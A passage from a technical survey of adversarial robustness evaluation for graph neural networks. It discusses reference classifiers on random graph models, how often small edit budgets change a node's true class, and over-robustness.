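| 15–20 | 2 | 93.2 | 78.7 | 39.9 | 42.9 |
| 15–20 | 5 | 99.1 | 97.7 | 85.9 | 91.3 |
| 90–100 | 2 | 94.6 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 66.1 |
| 90–100 | 5 | 98.2 | 82.8 | 61.1 | 64.7 |

Adversarial graphs exist even when the correct label is certain. Extra rounds of message passing protected the model on small graphs but not on large ones, perhaps because five rounds cover most of a 20-node graph but much less of a 100-node graph. In two of the successful attacks that Dai and colleagues drew, the attacker joined nodes four steps apart within one component, and the model counted one component too few.

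*Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach to problems that are too hard to solve again after every edit. The paper calls a set of permitted changes sound if one can prove the right answer for every changed problem, and efficient if one can do so without running a solver.

One of their problems is satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula consists of clauses, each of which needs at least one true literal (a variable or its negation). NeuroSAT, a GNN, represents the formula as a graph with nodes for literals and clauses and an edge between each clause and every literal it contains. Adding a literal to a clause or removing one therefore adds or removes an edge.

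The formula ($a$ or $b$ or not $c$) and ($a$ or $c$) is true when $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ is false. Given this solution, the attacker may add and remove literals as long as each clause keeps one literal that the solution makes true. The first clause must keep $a$, and the second must keep $a$ or $c$. The solution then still works, so the formula is still satisfiable. If a formula has no solution, the attacker may remove literals as long as each clause keeps at least one, because a shorter clause is harder to satisfy. The attacker may also add clauses, because extra requirements cannot create a solution.

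The rule forbids some edits that would preserve the label. For example, removing $a$ from the first clause leaves a formula that is true when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all true, so the label would not change, but the rule forbids this edit because it breaks the known solution. An evaluation based on such rules never mislabels a changed graph, though it may miss some adversarial ones.

Their other problem is the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Here the attacker adds a city, which changes the answer, but in a way that Geisler and colleagues can predict. Suppose the shortest route visits P and Q in succession. Inserting the new city Z between them adds a detour of

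$$\omega(P,Z) + \omega(Q,Z) - \omega(P,Q),$$

where $\omega$ is the distance between two cities. If this detour is shorter than the one for any other pair of cities, the new shortest route is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q. To see why, take any route through all the cities and remove Z from it. What remains is a route through the old cities, so it is at least as long as the old optimum, and Z had added at least the smallest detour.

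For example, the shortest route through four cities at the corners of a square with sides of 10 is 40 long. A fifth city, 1 unit outside the middle of one side, adds about 0.2 if the route visits it between the two nearest corners, and at least 3 if the route visits it between any other two corners. The new shortest route is therefore about 40.2 long.

Geisler and colleagues compare the model's output with the updated answer, so a change to the problem may also change its answer, and a solver that wrongly keeps the old one counts as mistaken. The budget therefore no longer has to protect the label and only limits how far the changed problem instances may depart from the training data. Small changes easily fooled the neural solvers they tested for both problems.

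These methods work because the graph determines the answer. No algorithm computes a paper's subject from its words and citations, so a study of Cora needs some other reference.

### Human labellers

If people serve as the reference, as they may naturally do because they assigned the labels in many benchmark graphs, the result depends on what they see. Someone who reads paper P will say it is about probabilistic methods, whatever an attacker does to its citations. With that reference, no edit to the links changes the class, so every changed prediction at a correctly classified node counts as an error, as in the conventional evaluation. To judge which class the recorded graph supports, the labeller would have to work from the same list of words and set of links as the model.

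People can do this for small neighbourhoods. Dai and colleagues drew the neighbourhoods of a few papers that a GCN had misclassified after an attack, and marked each paper's class. In one drawing, the attacker had removed a link between the target and a paper of the same class, but the target still had other links to that class, so the researchers concluded that the GCN was over-sensitive. In another, they judged the changed prediction to be reasonable.

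For node classification, they let attackers delete only one edge within two steps of the target, which lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81 to about 71 per cent. Deleting two would have lowered it to 60 per cent or less, but they ruled this out because nodes have so few edges that a second deletion might change the true label.

Relying on human judgement would also take too much work. An attack like Nettack may consider thousands of candidate edges before each edit, and no person could judge whether each one would change the true class. People could at most review the finished graphs, which would be enough to discard false successes but would not steer the attacker towards changes that preserve the class.

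### The Bayes-optimal classifier of a random graph model

If researchers generate the graph themselves, they know exactly how classes give rise to links and features. Gosch and colleagues used the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), a random graph model with known edge probabilities within and between classes and Gaussian node features. For any graph, changed or not, they can calculate how probable each class is for the target. Their reference picks the most probable one,

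$$g(X, A, y)_v = \arg\max_c \; P(y_v = c \mid X, A, y),$$

where $y$ holds the labels of the other nodes. They proved that no classifier makes fewer errors on average for a node newly added to a labelled graph. The reference changes its answer exactly when another class becomes the most likely one, which is what a change in semantic content means.

This makes it the most principled of the references, but it still makes errors because some nodes look like members of the wrong class by chance. Its accuracy on Gosch and colleagues' graphs ranged from 89.7 per cent, with nearly uninformative features, to 99.8 per cent, with very informative ones.

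The reference classifier also has more information than the models under test, because it uses the labels of all the other nodes and the true parameters of the random graph model. An ordinary GNN learns from labels during training but classifies a new node from features and links alone. When the two disagree, the GNN may have used its inputs poorly, or it may have lacked information that the reference had.

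A deeper objection is that the reference classifier calculates probabilities as if the random process had produced the whole changed graph, although an attacker produced part of it. Someone who suspected tampering would give less weight to an unlikely link and might reasonably keep the old class. Measured against the reference, that judgement would count as a failure to notice the change. Whether this is a fault depends on the aim. The reference's assumption is correct for finding which class the recorded graph supports, but it may not be for a bank that wants to know whether an account really belongs to a fraudster.

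The main practical limit is that nobody knows the process that generated Cora or any other real graph. Gosch and colleagues could therefore measure changes of class exactly in their random graphs, but not in the citation networks they also studied.

### Latent representations as the standard

Yuan and colleagues wanted an attack that preserves the class on real graphs. Their method, AHSG, uses the internal vectors that a GCN computes for each node, called latent representations, as a stand-in for semantic content. They assume that the representation of node $j$ in class $i$ has two parts,

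$$h_j = d_j\,P(i) + e_j\,T(j).$$

The vector $P(i)$ holds what they call the primary semantics, which all members of the class share and which determine the class. The vector $T(j)$ holds the secondary semantics, which belong to the individual node and matter less for the task. The numbers $d_j$ and $e_j$ set the size of each part. They took the idea from a method for image data sets with rare classes. That method treats each image as a class centre plus an individual shift.

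The attack has three steps:

1. It trains a surrogate GCN on the clean graph and records the output of the first layer for every node.
2. It replaces the representation of each node whose label it knows with a weighted average over known members of the same class. It chooses the weights so that the surrogate's second layer makes as many mistakes as possible, with a penalty for moving far from the original representations.
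3. It searches for edge changes, within a budget, that make the first layer produce representations close to the altered ones.

The case for preservation rests on the averaging. With weights $\alpha_k$, the average over a class is

$$\frac{\sum_k \alpha_k h_k}{\sum_k \alpha_k} = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k d_k}{\sum_k \alpha_k}\,P(i) + \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k e_k\,T(k)}{\sum_k \alpha_k}.$$

The result still contains a multiple of $P(i)$ and a mixture of individual parts. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the attack changes only the secondary semantics. They add that the penalty keeps the multiple of $P(i)$ from becoming too small.

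Using a GCN to judge whether an attack on GCNs preserves the class looks circular. Yuan and colleagues avoid a contradiction by basing the class on the form of the representation instead of on the surrogate's predictions. If those predictions were the reference, no attack could succeed against the surrogate, because the same prediction would have to both change and stay the same.

But this form proves very little, because any vector fits it if $T(j)$ is whatever remains after subtracting the shared part. The formula protects the class only if the individual parts contain no evidence about it, and the method does not check this. For example, if a paper on probabilistic methods mostly discusses neural networks, its individual part points towards neural networks, and an average that gives such papers heavy weight will too. The published constraints also allow negative weights, which could make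 the multiple of $P(i)$ vanish or change sign. The penalty discourages this but does not rule it out. Finally, the third step only approximates the altered representations, so even a sound argument about them would not fully apply to the graph that the attacker produces.

In addition to this argument, Yuan and colleagues attacked CSBM graphs of 1,000 nodes and used the Bayes-optimal classifier as a separate reference. This classifier does not depend on the surrogate, so the check is not circular. The table gives, in per cent, the GCN's accuracy and the share of nodes that the reference classified correctly both before and after each attack.

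| Attack | GCN accuracy | Reference correct before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 92.4 |
| AHSG | 58.6 | 90.3 |
| PGD | 60.7 | 83.2 |
| GradArgmax | 63.2 | 80.2 |
| Metattack | 65.3 | 81.0 |

The reference classifier correctly classified 92.4 per cent of nodes on the clean graph, so no attack could score higher than that. AHSG changed the classifier's predictions for about 2 per cent of those nodes, and the other attacks changed them for 10 to 13 per cent. AHSG also lowered the GCN's accuracy the most.

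These figures put a lower limit on the number of truly adversarial cases. AHSG caused the GCN to newly misclassify at least 13.8 per cent of nodes, while the reference classifier was wrong before or after the attack on only 9.7 per cent. If both figures cover the same nodes, at least 4 per cent of nodes meet all three of Gosch and colleagues' conditions. For each of the other attacks, the share of nodes on which the reference classifier failed was larger than the drop in the GCN's accuracy, so the same calculation gives a lower limit of zero. Those attacks probably produced some truly adversarial cases too, but the averages are not enough to confirm it.

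However, the synthetic graphs favour AHSG, because each node's features in a CSBM are the average for its class plus random noise, which is very nearly the structure that Yuan and colleagues assume. The features of real papers may not have this structure. On Cora, with changes to 10 per cent of the edges, AHSG lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.3 to 64.6 per cent, while PGD lowered it to 70.8 per cent. Without a Bayes-optimal reference for Cora, we cannot tell how much of AHSG's larger reduction comes from papers whose class the attack preserved.

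## How often small edge budgets change the most likely class

Gosch and colleagues used random graphs to measure how many edits at a node are needed to change its most likely class. When the features were only weakly informative, adding three links was enough to change it for nearly half of the nodes. The result depends only on the random graph, the budget and the Bayes-optimal classifier used as the reference, not on any GNN.

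### The contextual stochastic block model

Their CSBM builds a graph with two classes, one node at a time. Each new node goes through three steps:

1. A fair coin decides its class.
2. Its features come from a Gaussian distribution centred on the mean of its class, which is $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other.
3. It links to each existing node with probability $p$ if the two share a class and $q$ if they do not.

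With link probabilities of $p = 0.63$ per cent within a class and $q = 0.15$ per cent between classes, a node that joins a graph of 1,000 nodes has on average 3.15 links to its own class and 0.75 to the other. These values are meant to match Cora, where the averages are 3.16 and 0.74. Each node has 21 features, and $K$ is the distance between the two class means in standard deviations. At $K = 0.1$ the features are almost useless, while at $K = 5$ a classifier that ignores the links is 99.3 per cent accurate.

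### Adding up the evidence for one node

The Bayes classifier compares how well the two classes explain a node's features and links. The coin is fair, so neither class starts with an advantage. Once the class is fixed, the features and the individual links are independent of each other, so their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add up. The log-odds in favour of class $c$ over the other class $\bar c$ are

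$$L_v = \log\frac{P(X_v \mid c)}{P(X_v \mid \bar c)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(A_{vi} \mid c, y_i)}{P(A_{vi} \mid \bar c, y_i)},$$

where $y_i$ is the known class of node $i$. The classifier chooses $c$ if $L_v$ is positive. Every other node in the graph contributes one term to the sum, whether or not it has a link to $v$.

| Class of the other node | Linked to $v$ | Not linked to $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ | $\log(p/q) = +1.435$ | $-0.0048$ |
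| $\bar c$ | $\log(q/p) = -1.435$ | $+0.0048$ |

A missing link is very weak evidence because most pairs of nodes have no link anyway. If the classes are equally large, the missing links to one class almost cancel those to the other. Ignoring them leaves

$$L_v \approx F + 1.435\,(s - t),$$

where $F$ is the feature evidence, $s$ the number of links to class $c$ and $t$ the number of links to the other class.

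For example, a node might have three same-class neighbours, one cross-class neighbour and feature evidence of 0.5, the average at $K = 1$. An attacker adds links from this node to the other class.

| Links added | Log-odds of the old class | Probability of the old class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.37 | 97% |
| 1 | 1.94 | 87% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | −0.94 | 28% |

Adding two links cancels the evidence from the node's original neighbourhood, leaving only its features as evidence, and adding a third changes the most likely class. The node is still far from clearly belonging to the other class, but the reference classifier reports only the most likely class.

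Treating the classes as equal in size is usually harmless. In a graph of 1,000 nodes, assigning classes by coin flip typically makes one class about 32 nodes larger than the other, which shifts the log-odds by 0.15, a tenth of the effect of one link. For only two added links to change a node's most likely class, its own class would need to be about 100 nodes larger than the other.

### The cheapest way to change the class

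Gosch and colleagues proved that an attacker's best edits are adding links to the other class and deleting links within the target's class. Each lowers the log-odds by 1.44, including the lost evidence from the missing link. The other two kinds of edit raise them by 1.44. Because these changes add up, the attacker can mix additions and deletions in any order. On the example node, deleting all three same-class links would therefore work as well as adding three cross-class ones. The proof assumes homophily, meaning $p > q$.

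The attacker's choice of nodes within the other class does not matter, because the Bayes classifier is given every neighbour's label and does not need the neighbour's features. Consistent with this, in experiments at $K = 1$ with a budget of three, links to the most similar nodes of the other class changed the most likely class of 46.8 per cent of targets, compared with 46.9 per cent for the least similar nodes and 46.4 per cent for random ones.

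Nettack changed the most likely class in 43.6 per cent of cases. At $K = 0.1$ it did so in only 35.7 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for links to similar nodes. Its simplified surrogate model learned little from the poor features at this setting, so Nettack sometimes proposed edits that made the original class more likely.

### Rates of class change by budget

For each value of $K$, Gosch and colleagues generated ten training graphs of 1,000 nodes and sampled 1,000 target nodes per graph, adding each target separately. They linked each target to the most similar nodes of the other class until the budget ran out, and checked whether the Bayes classifier's prediction for the target had changed. The table gives the percentage of targets whose prediction changed. The last two budgets depend on the target's degree, and Zügner and colleagues used the largest for Nettack.

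| $K$ | 1 link added | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | Degree | Degree + 2 | *Accuracy from features alone* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.3 | 35.9 | 58.5 | 76.5 | 75.7 | 100 | 50.8 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 31.2 | 53.8 | 73.0 | 60.0 | 100 | 59.0 |
| 1 | 9.1 | 25.7 | 46.8 | 66.6 | 55.4 | 99.4 | 68.4 |
| 1.5 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 38.2 | 58.1 | 49.1 | 92.9 | 76.5 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 14.1 | 28.8 | 47.0 | 39.6 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
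| 3 | 1.9 | 6.2 | 14.3 | 25.7 | 21.9 | 51.7 | 92.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 24.8 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 9.1 | 99.3 |

Small edge budgets change the most likely class less often as the separation $K$ rises, because an attacker who can change only links has to outweigh the evidence from the features. That evidence averages $K^2/2$, which is equivalent to about a third of a link at $K = 1$, three links at $K = 3$ and nearly nine at $K = 5$.

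The formula also explains the results for the last two budgets. Adding as many cross-class links as the node has links in total cancels every same-class link and leaves log-odds of about $F - 2.87t$. If the node started with no cross-class links, the link evidence now cancels exactly, and its features alone determine the most likely class. Two further links lower the log-odds by another 2.87. At $K = 1$, the feature evidence exceeds 2.87 for only about 1 per cent of nodes, so the class almost always changes.

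Gosch and colleagues describe these figures as lower bounds because they built only one altered graph per target and budget. If the target's most likely class changed in that graph, the perturbation set contains a class-changing graph. An unchanged class does not by itself rule out other such graphs, but their theorem largely does so in this model, since no other choice of edits at the target lowers the log-odds further.

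The figures are probably low for a different reason, which is that the count leaves out some nodes. It must exclude those that the Bayes classifier misclassifies on the clean graph, because the figures reach 100 per cent at $K = 0.1$, where these are about a tenth of the nodes and extra links to the wrong class would not change their most likely class. An attacker could change it by adding links to the correct class instead. The count also seems to exclude nodes that a plain neural network misclassified from their features, because the edits came from attacks on such a network. If every linked node that the Bayes classifier gets right is counted, the formula gives about 12 per cent for one edit at $K = 1$ and 52 per cent for three, instead of 9.1 and 46.8.

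Each percentage is the share of nodes whose most likely class can change. The share of altered graphs in which it does change can be much smaller. For the example node, three edits change the class only if all three shift the evidence away from the original class, which happens in about one in eight of the graphs that differ by three edits at that node. With six edits, the class changes in about one in nine. Most of the perturbation set therefore preserves the class even for a node that the table counts as changed. An evaluation cannot rely on this, because attackers do not choose edits at random, and the edits that best fool a GNN on a homophilic graph tend to change the evidence.

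### A check on a preferential-attachment model

The CSBM's degree distribution has no power-law tail, whereas many real networks have a few nodes with very many links. Gosch and colleagues therefore repeated part of their study on a preferential-attachment model. Each new node draws two neighbours. The chance of drawing a given node is proportional to its number of links plus one, multiplied by an affinity that is higher within a class than between classes. The model generates node features in the same way as the CSBM.

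They proved that the most effective edits are the same in this model. With the affinities they took from Cora's averages, each link contributes about 1.45 to the log-odds, almost the same as before. A new node with two same-class links and average features at $K = 1$ would therefore again need three cross-class links to change class, while a node with one link to each class would need only one more cross-class link.

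For this model, Gosch and colleagues reported how GNNs behave after the class has changed, and the results resembled those on CSBMs. They did not report how often the class changes at each budget, so the check supports the mechanism but leaves the percentages in the table untested. The targets also do not represent the whole graph, because each one joins last with about two links, and only early nodes gain many. They considered a block model with adjustable degrees instead, but it needs every node's expected degree in advance and has no rule for adding a new node.

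### A paper's subject does not depend on its citations

The main objection to this experiment is that adding three citations to a paper on neural networks doesn't change what the paper is about. The objection holds even in the CSBM, where each node receives its class before its links, so editing the links afterwards doesn't change the class. The edits in the experiment change which class is most likely given the graph, though Gosch and colleagues sometimes describe this as a change in ground-truth labels.

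Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, formally define the two positions. Let $h$ be the classifier, $c$ the function that gives the correct label, $x$ the original input and $x'$ the changed one. Under the corrupted-instance definition, an attack succeeds if $h(x') \ne c(x)$, which compares the prediction with the original input's correct label. Under the error-region definition, it succeeds if $h(x') \ne c(x')$, which uses the changed input's correct label instead. The two definitions agree whenever small changes don't alter the correct label. Diochnos and colleagues generally preferred the error-region definition because it counts only real misclassifications. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the corrupted-instance definition because changed inputs usually come without labels.

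If the label is a fact about the paper that a labeller determines by reading it, then $c(x') = c(x)$ for every edit to the links, and the rate of class change is zero at every budget. If the label means the most likely class given the graph, then $c$ is the Bayes classifier, and the table shows how often a changed prediction would be correct.

Much of the theory of block models uses the intrinsic view. *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025) treats the labels of a CSBM as hidden causes to recover from the graph and features. In *Optimal Robust Community Detection*, Hopkins, Hua and colleagues (2026) let an adversary add or remove a small constant fraction of edges in a two-class block model without features, and still score the recovered labels against the original ones. Their algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best accuracy possible on the clean graph if the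 fraction is small enough and the communities are distinct enough to detect at all. The values of $p$ and $q$ that imitate Cora meet the second condition.

This result is consistent with the rates of class change in the table. Hopkins and colleagues measure accuracy over the whole graph, where a small total budget can cause errors on only a small share of nodes, whereas the table gives each target its own budget. Under heavier corruption, the graph alone may not be enough to recover the labels. The algorithm in *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (2026), which allows a more general kind of corruption, has to query an oracle for some of the true labels.

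Even on the intrinsic reading, the experiment is evidence of a limit on what classifiers can achieve. After three added links, the example node has three neighbours in its own class and four in the other. Among unattacked nodes with the same links and feature evidence, only 28 per cent belong to the old class. A classifier that predicts the old class for all such nodes is right about the attacked node but wrong about 72 per cent of the unattacked ones. No classifier can avoid errors on both without some way to tell attacked nodes from unattacked ones, so a misclassification here is weak evidence that a GNN is brittle.

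A defender who expects attacks can also use the fact that seven links split three to four are rare in this model, since most nodes have only a few links, mostly within one class. Suppose the attacker adds exactly three cross-class links to some share of the nodes, picking the new neighbours at random. By Bayes' rule, the example node's old class becomes the more likely one again once that share exceeds about 7 per cent. The Bayes classifier in the experiment assumes that this share is zero.

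Certified defences treat the original label as correct. *AuditVotes* (2025) certifies that a node's prediction stays the same on every graph within given numbers of added and deleted edges, and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) aims to give a similar guarantee when an attacker alters the training graph or its labels. For the example node, a certificate covering three edits would guarantee the original prediction even on a graph where the other class is two and a half times as likely. This guarantee is useful if the label is intrinsic and tampering is common, but not if the links are genuine.

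*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) objects, much as Suggala and colleagues do, that requiring constant answers can make even the true function count as non-robust. In the CSBM, a conventional evaluation would count attacks on the Bayes classifier itself as successful for 46.8 per cent of targets at $K = 1$ with three edits.

Some researchers instead treat a node's links as determining its true class. In a case study, *Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes a quantum-computing paper in Citeseer whose true label changes from physics to computer science as computer scientists begin to cite it. The only evidence for the change is a GCN's new prediction, so the case cannot show whether that prediction was right. Physics is also not among the six Citeseer classes that the study lists. New citations can show who finds a paper useful,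 but a reader would not normally reclassify the paper because of them. Treating links as determining the class fits better where they partly define it, as with membership of a social group.

### From random graphs to real ones

The percentages in the table follow almost entirely from $p$, $q$, $K$ and the distribution of links, so they apply to a real graph only as far as the model does. The number of links is the most reliable part of the comparison, because low degrees are even more common in Cora than in the CSBM. In the real graphs that Gosch and colleagues describe, the average node has 1.6 more same-class than cross-class links in Citeseer, 2.4 more in Cora and 4.2 more in ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers. If features had no effect and all the cross-class links led to one rival class, these margins would roughly equal the number of edits needed to reach a tie.

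Choosing a suitable value of $K$ for Cora is harder. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a network that ignored all links classified 61.8 per cent of Cora papers correctly. Guessing among seven equally large classes would succeed only 14 per cent of the time, so the papers' words are more informative than 61.8 per cent accuracy would suggest in a two-class graph. If the seven class means were all equally far apart, that accuracy would correspond to a $K$ of about 2.3.

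Seven classes also make each link more informative. Cora's cross-class links are spread over six other classes, so a link to any particular wrong class is rare. A seven-class model with the same average numbers of links would give each link log-odds of about 3.2 instead of 1.4. The average feature evidence would then equal the evidence from about 0.8 of a link. The ratio is the same at $K = 1.5$ in the two-class model, where three edits changed the class of 38 per cent of targets. This comparison is rough, because word features are not Gaussian and Cora's classes differ in size.

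The reference classifier also knows every neighbour's class, which a classifier on Cora usually does not. Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2023), in *Optimality of Message-Passing Architectures for Sparse Graphs*, derived the best classifier for large, sparse CSBMs when the neighbours' classes are unknown and it may use only nodes within a fixed distance. It again adds up logarithms, but each neighbour's contribution depends on its features. For a direct neighbour in the two-class model, the contribution is

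$$\log\frac{p\,r + q\,(1-r)}{q\,r + p\,(1-r)},$$

where $r$ is the probability, judging by the neighbour's own features, that it belongs to class $c$. A neighbour with uninformative features has $r = 0.5$ and contributes nothing.

When neighbours have no labels, it matters which node the attacker picks. Suppose each of the example node's four neighbours has feature evidence of 0.5 for its own class. Each link then contributes only 0.30, and the node starts at about 1.1 instead of 3.37. A single new link to a node whose features make the other class 95 per cent likely contributes −1.25, which is enough to change the most likely class. At $K = 1$, about four of the 500 nodes in the other class have features that strong, so one well-chosen edit can change the class where three were needed before.

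Real links are also less independent than those in the block model. Papers on one subject often cite each other, so two links to such papers probably provide less evidence than two unrelated links. A paper with many links inside one tight cluster may therefore be easier to move to another class than its degree suggests. Similarly, an added link to an isolated paper in another field might count for more than another link into the cluster, or for less if such links are usually mistakes. We cannot settle this with the block model, and no one has a Bayes classifier for the real graph.

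Yuan and colleagues later used the CSBM's Bayes classifier to compare individual attacks, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the count of how often each budget changes the most likely class on other graph models. Budgets of this size are still standard. The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues allows one to five edits per target, and the argument about changed evidence applies much less well to some of its graphs.

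The Wikipedia network Squirrel has five classes of similar size and a homophily of 0.21, about what random wiring would produce. A link to a member of some class is therefore little reason to put a page in that class, although links between particular pairs of classes may still be informative. Yet when Ngo and colleagues used the gradient-based attack FGA on ElasticGNN, a model designed to resist attacks, it misclassified 23 per cent of the targeted Squirrel pages after one edit and 43 per cent after five. Changed evidence about a page's class explains these errors less convincingly than similar ones on Cora, so they are more likely to reflect brittleness in the model.

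## Over-robustness: predictions that should have changed

A GNN can also fail by keeping a prediction that it should have changed, which Gosch and colleagues call over-robustness. In the notation of their definition of an adversarial graph, where $g$ is the reference classifier, a changed graph $\tilde G$ is an over-robust example for the model $f$ at node $v$ if

$$f(G)_v = g(G)_v, \qquad g(\tilde G)_v \ne g(G)_v, \qquad f(\tilde G)_v = g(G)_v.$$

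Both definitions require the prediction to match the node's class on the clean graph. In an over-robust example, the class then changes but the prediction doesn't, which is the reverse of an adversarial example. No perturbed graph can be both for the same node, but a model can have both faults at that node on different perturbed graphs. For example, if paper P's reference class is the most common class among its neighbours, a GNN might switch its prediction to genetic algorithms after the attacker adds one link to a paper with unusual words, yet keep its old prediction after the attacker replaces all three of P's links with links to genetic-algorithms papers that resemble P.

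### Perfect robustness without accuracy

Suppose a classifier labels every paper "neural networks". No attack can change its predictions, so it has no adversarial examples and gets a perfect score in a conventional evaluation. But it has an over-robust example for every neural-networks paper whose true class an attacker can change within the budget.

Nobody would deploy that classifier, because its low accuracy reveals the problem. A more realistic case is a plain neural network that reads each node's features and ignores all links. On the CSBM graphs at $K = 2$, this network was 83.0 per cent accurate, against 90.8 per cent for a GCN and 94.7 per cent for the Bayes classifier. Editing the links cannot change its predictions. Part of this robustness consists of ignoring real evidence, yet the network looks like a reasonable compromise when judged only by accuracy and conventional robustness.

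### The precedent in images

The same fault appeared first in image classifiers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes ordinary adversarial examples, which exploit a model's sensitivity, from invariance-based ones, which change the label a person would give but not the model's prediction. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but models trained to resist small changes still classify it as a 3.

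They also attacked a model that provably kept the correct label for 87 per cent of the test digits, however an attacker altered the pixels within a set limit. On invariance-based examples within that limit, the model agreed with human labellers on 60 per cent of those made by an algorithm and 12 per cent of those made by people. The guarantee held, but the original label it preserved was no longer correct for many of these images.

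Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to the measure of distance. A distance fits the labels only if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Edit counts on graphs fail this test badly. Adding forty links to other papers on probabilistic methods does not change P's class, but adding four links to papers on genetic algorithms does. A budget of four edits therefore allows the change of class and rules out the harmless edit. There is no easy repair, because anyone with a distance that fit the labels could already solve the classification problem by giving each new input the label of its nearest labelled example.

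Excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance do not always trade off against each other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that in a linear model the two depend on different properties of the weight matrix. The largest singular value determines how far a small input change can move the output, and the null space contains the input changes that have no effect.

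In practice, though, training against one fault can worsen the other. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained a digit classifier on attacked images with their original labels. Its accuracy rose from 0 to 88.9 per cent on ordinary adversarial examples but fell from 80.0 to 57.9 per cent on invariance-based ones. Training on both kinds at once gave accuracies of 79.0 and 71.0 per cent, respectively.

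People had to label the invariance-based examples. When Rauter and colleagues retrained an ordinary model on such examples using the generating algorithm's labels, its accuracy on normal digits fell from 99.9 to 7.9 per cent. With human labels, it fell only to 95.0 per cent. Correcting over-robustness therefore requires a trustworthy source of labels, which is harder to find for a citation network than for handwritten digits.

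### The over-robust share

To measure over-robustness across a whole graph, Gosch and colleagues count how many edits a model withstands at each target before its prediction changes. They divide by the node's degree, since three edits mean more to a paper with two links than to one with thirty, and average over the targets. This gives the conventional robustness $R(f)$. They then repeat the count but stop at the point where the reference classifier changes its answer, which gives $R(f,g)$. The over-robust share is

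$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

In the following example, each of three nodes has an edit budget equal to its degree.

| Node | Links | Edits the GNN withstands | Edits the class withstands | Edits that count towards $R(f,g)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Here $R(f) = \tfrac13(\tfrac22 + \tfrac24 + \tfrac55) \approx 0.83$ and $R(f,g) = \tfrac13(\tfrac12 + \tfrac24 + \tfrac35) \approx 0.53$, so over-robustness makes up $1 - 0.53/0.83$, or 36 per cent, of the measured robustness. The share of nodes that are over-robust is higher, at two of three.

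A low share of over-robustness does not by itself show that a model is good. At node B, the GNN's prediction changes after two edits although the true class would stay the same through four, and this error does not raise the share. Gosch and colleagues therefore also compute how much of the justified robustness a model achieves, $R(f,g)/R(g)$, where $R(g)$ is the robustness of the reference classifier. In the example, $R(g)$ is 0.70 and the ratio is 0.76. They then take the harmonic mean of this ratio and the fraction of the measured robustness that is justified, here 0.64, which gives 0.70. A model scores 1 only if its predictions change exactly when they should.

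### Results on random graphs

Gosch and colleagues measured the over-robust share on the same CSBM graphs, with the Bayes classifier as the reference and a local budget equal to the target's degree. Their main attack is deliberately weak. It again links the target to the most similar nodes of the other class, which changes the evidence about the class but gives the GNN little new feature information.

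The table gives the share in per cent at $K = 0.5$. APPNP classifies nodes by their features and then spreads the predictions along the links, GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and GraphSAGE is the model of Hamilton and colleagues. Unlike Nettack, GR-BCD uses the gradients of the model it attacks. Gosch and colleagues did not run GR-BCD on the last two models.

| Model | Accuracy | Links to similar nodes (weak attack) | Links to random nodes of the other class | Nettack | GR-BCD |
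|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.5 | 30.3 | 29.2 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| APPNP | 76.7 | 30.1 | 27.8 | 10.1 | 13.1 |
| GAT | 77.6 | 29.2 | 27.9 | 15.1 | 9.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 70.6 | 32.3 | 29.9 | 17.7 | – |
| Network that ignores links | 57.2 | 35.6 | 35.0 | 26.4 | – |

Under the weak attack, 30.3 per cent of the GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. The network that ignores links never changes its prediction when links are edited, so its 35.6 per cent is effectively the maximum for this attack, and all the GNNs come close to it. The share falls as features become more informative, because it then takes more edits to change a node's actual class. For the GCN it was 25.7 per cent at $K = 1$, 14.1 per cent at $K = 2$ and 5.2 per cent at $K = 3$.

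Strong attacks such as Nettack and GR-BCD usually change the prediction before the class has changed. The count then stops early and leaves little robustness that could be unjustified, so the lower figures under these attacks do not show that the GCN follows the class more faithfully. Under a weak attack, the count can continue past the change of class. An evaluator therefore needs weak attacks to find over-robust examples and strong attacks to find adversarial examples.

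Attack strength also affects which model looks best. Label propagation, an older method that classifies a node by spreading known labels along the links, is the clearest case. When the attacker added random links to the other class, conventional robustness ranked it last by a wide margin at every value of $K$. When robustness was measured against the Bayes classifier instead, it ranked first at $K = 0.5$ and below. The conventional measure had counted its changed predictions as errors even when the node's class had changed.

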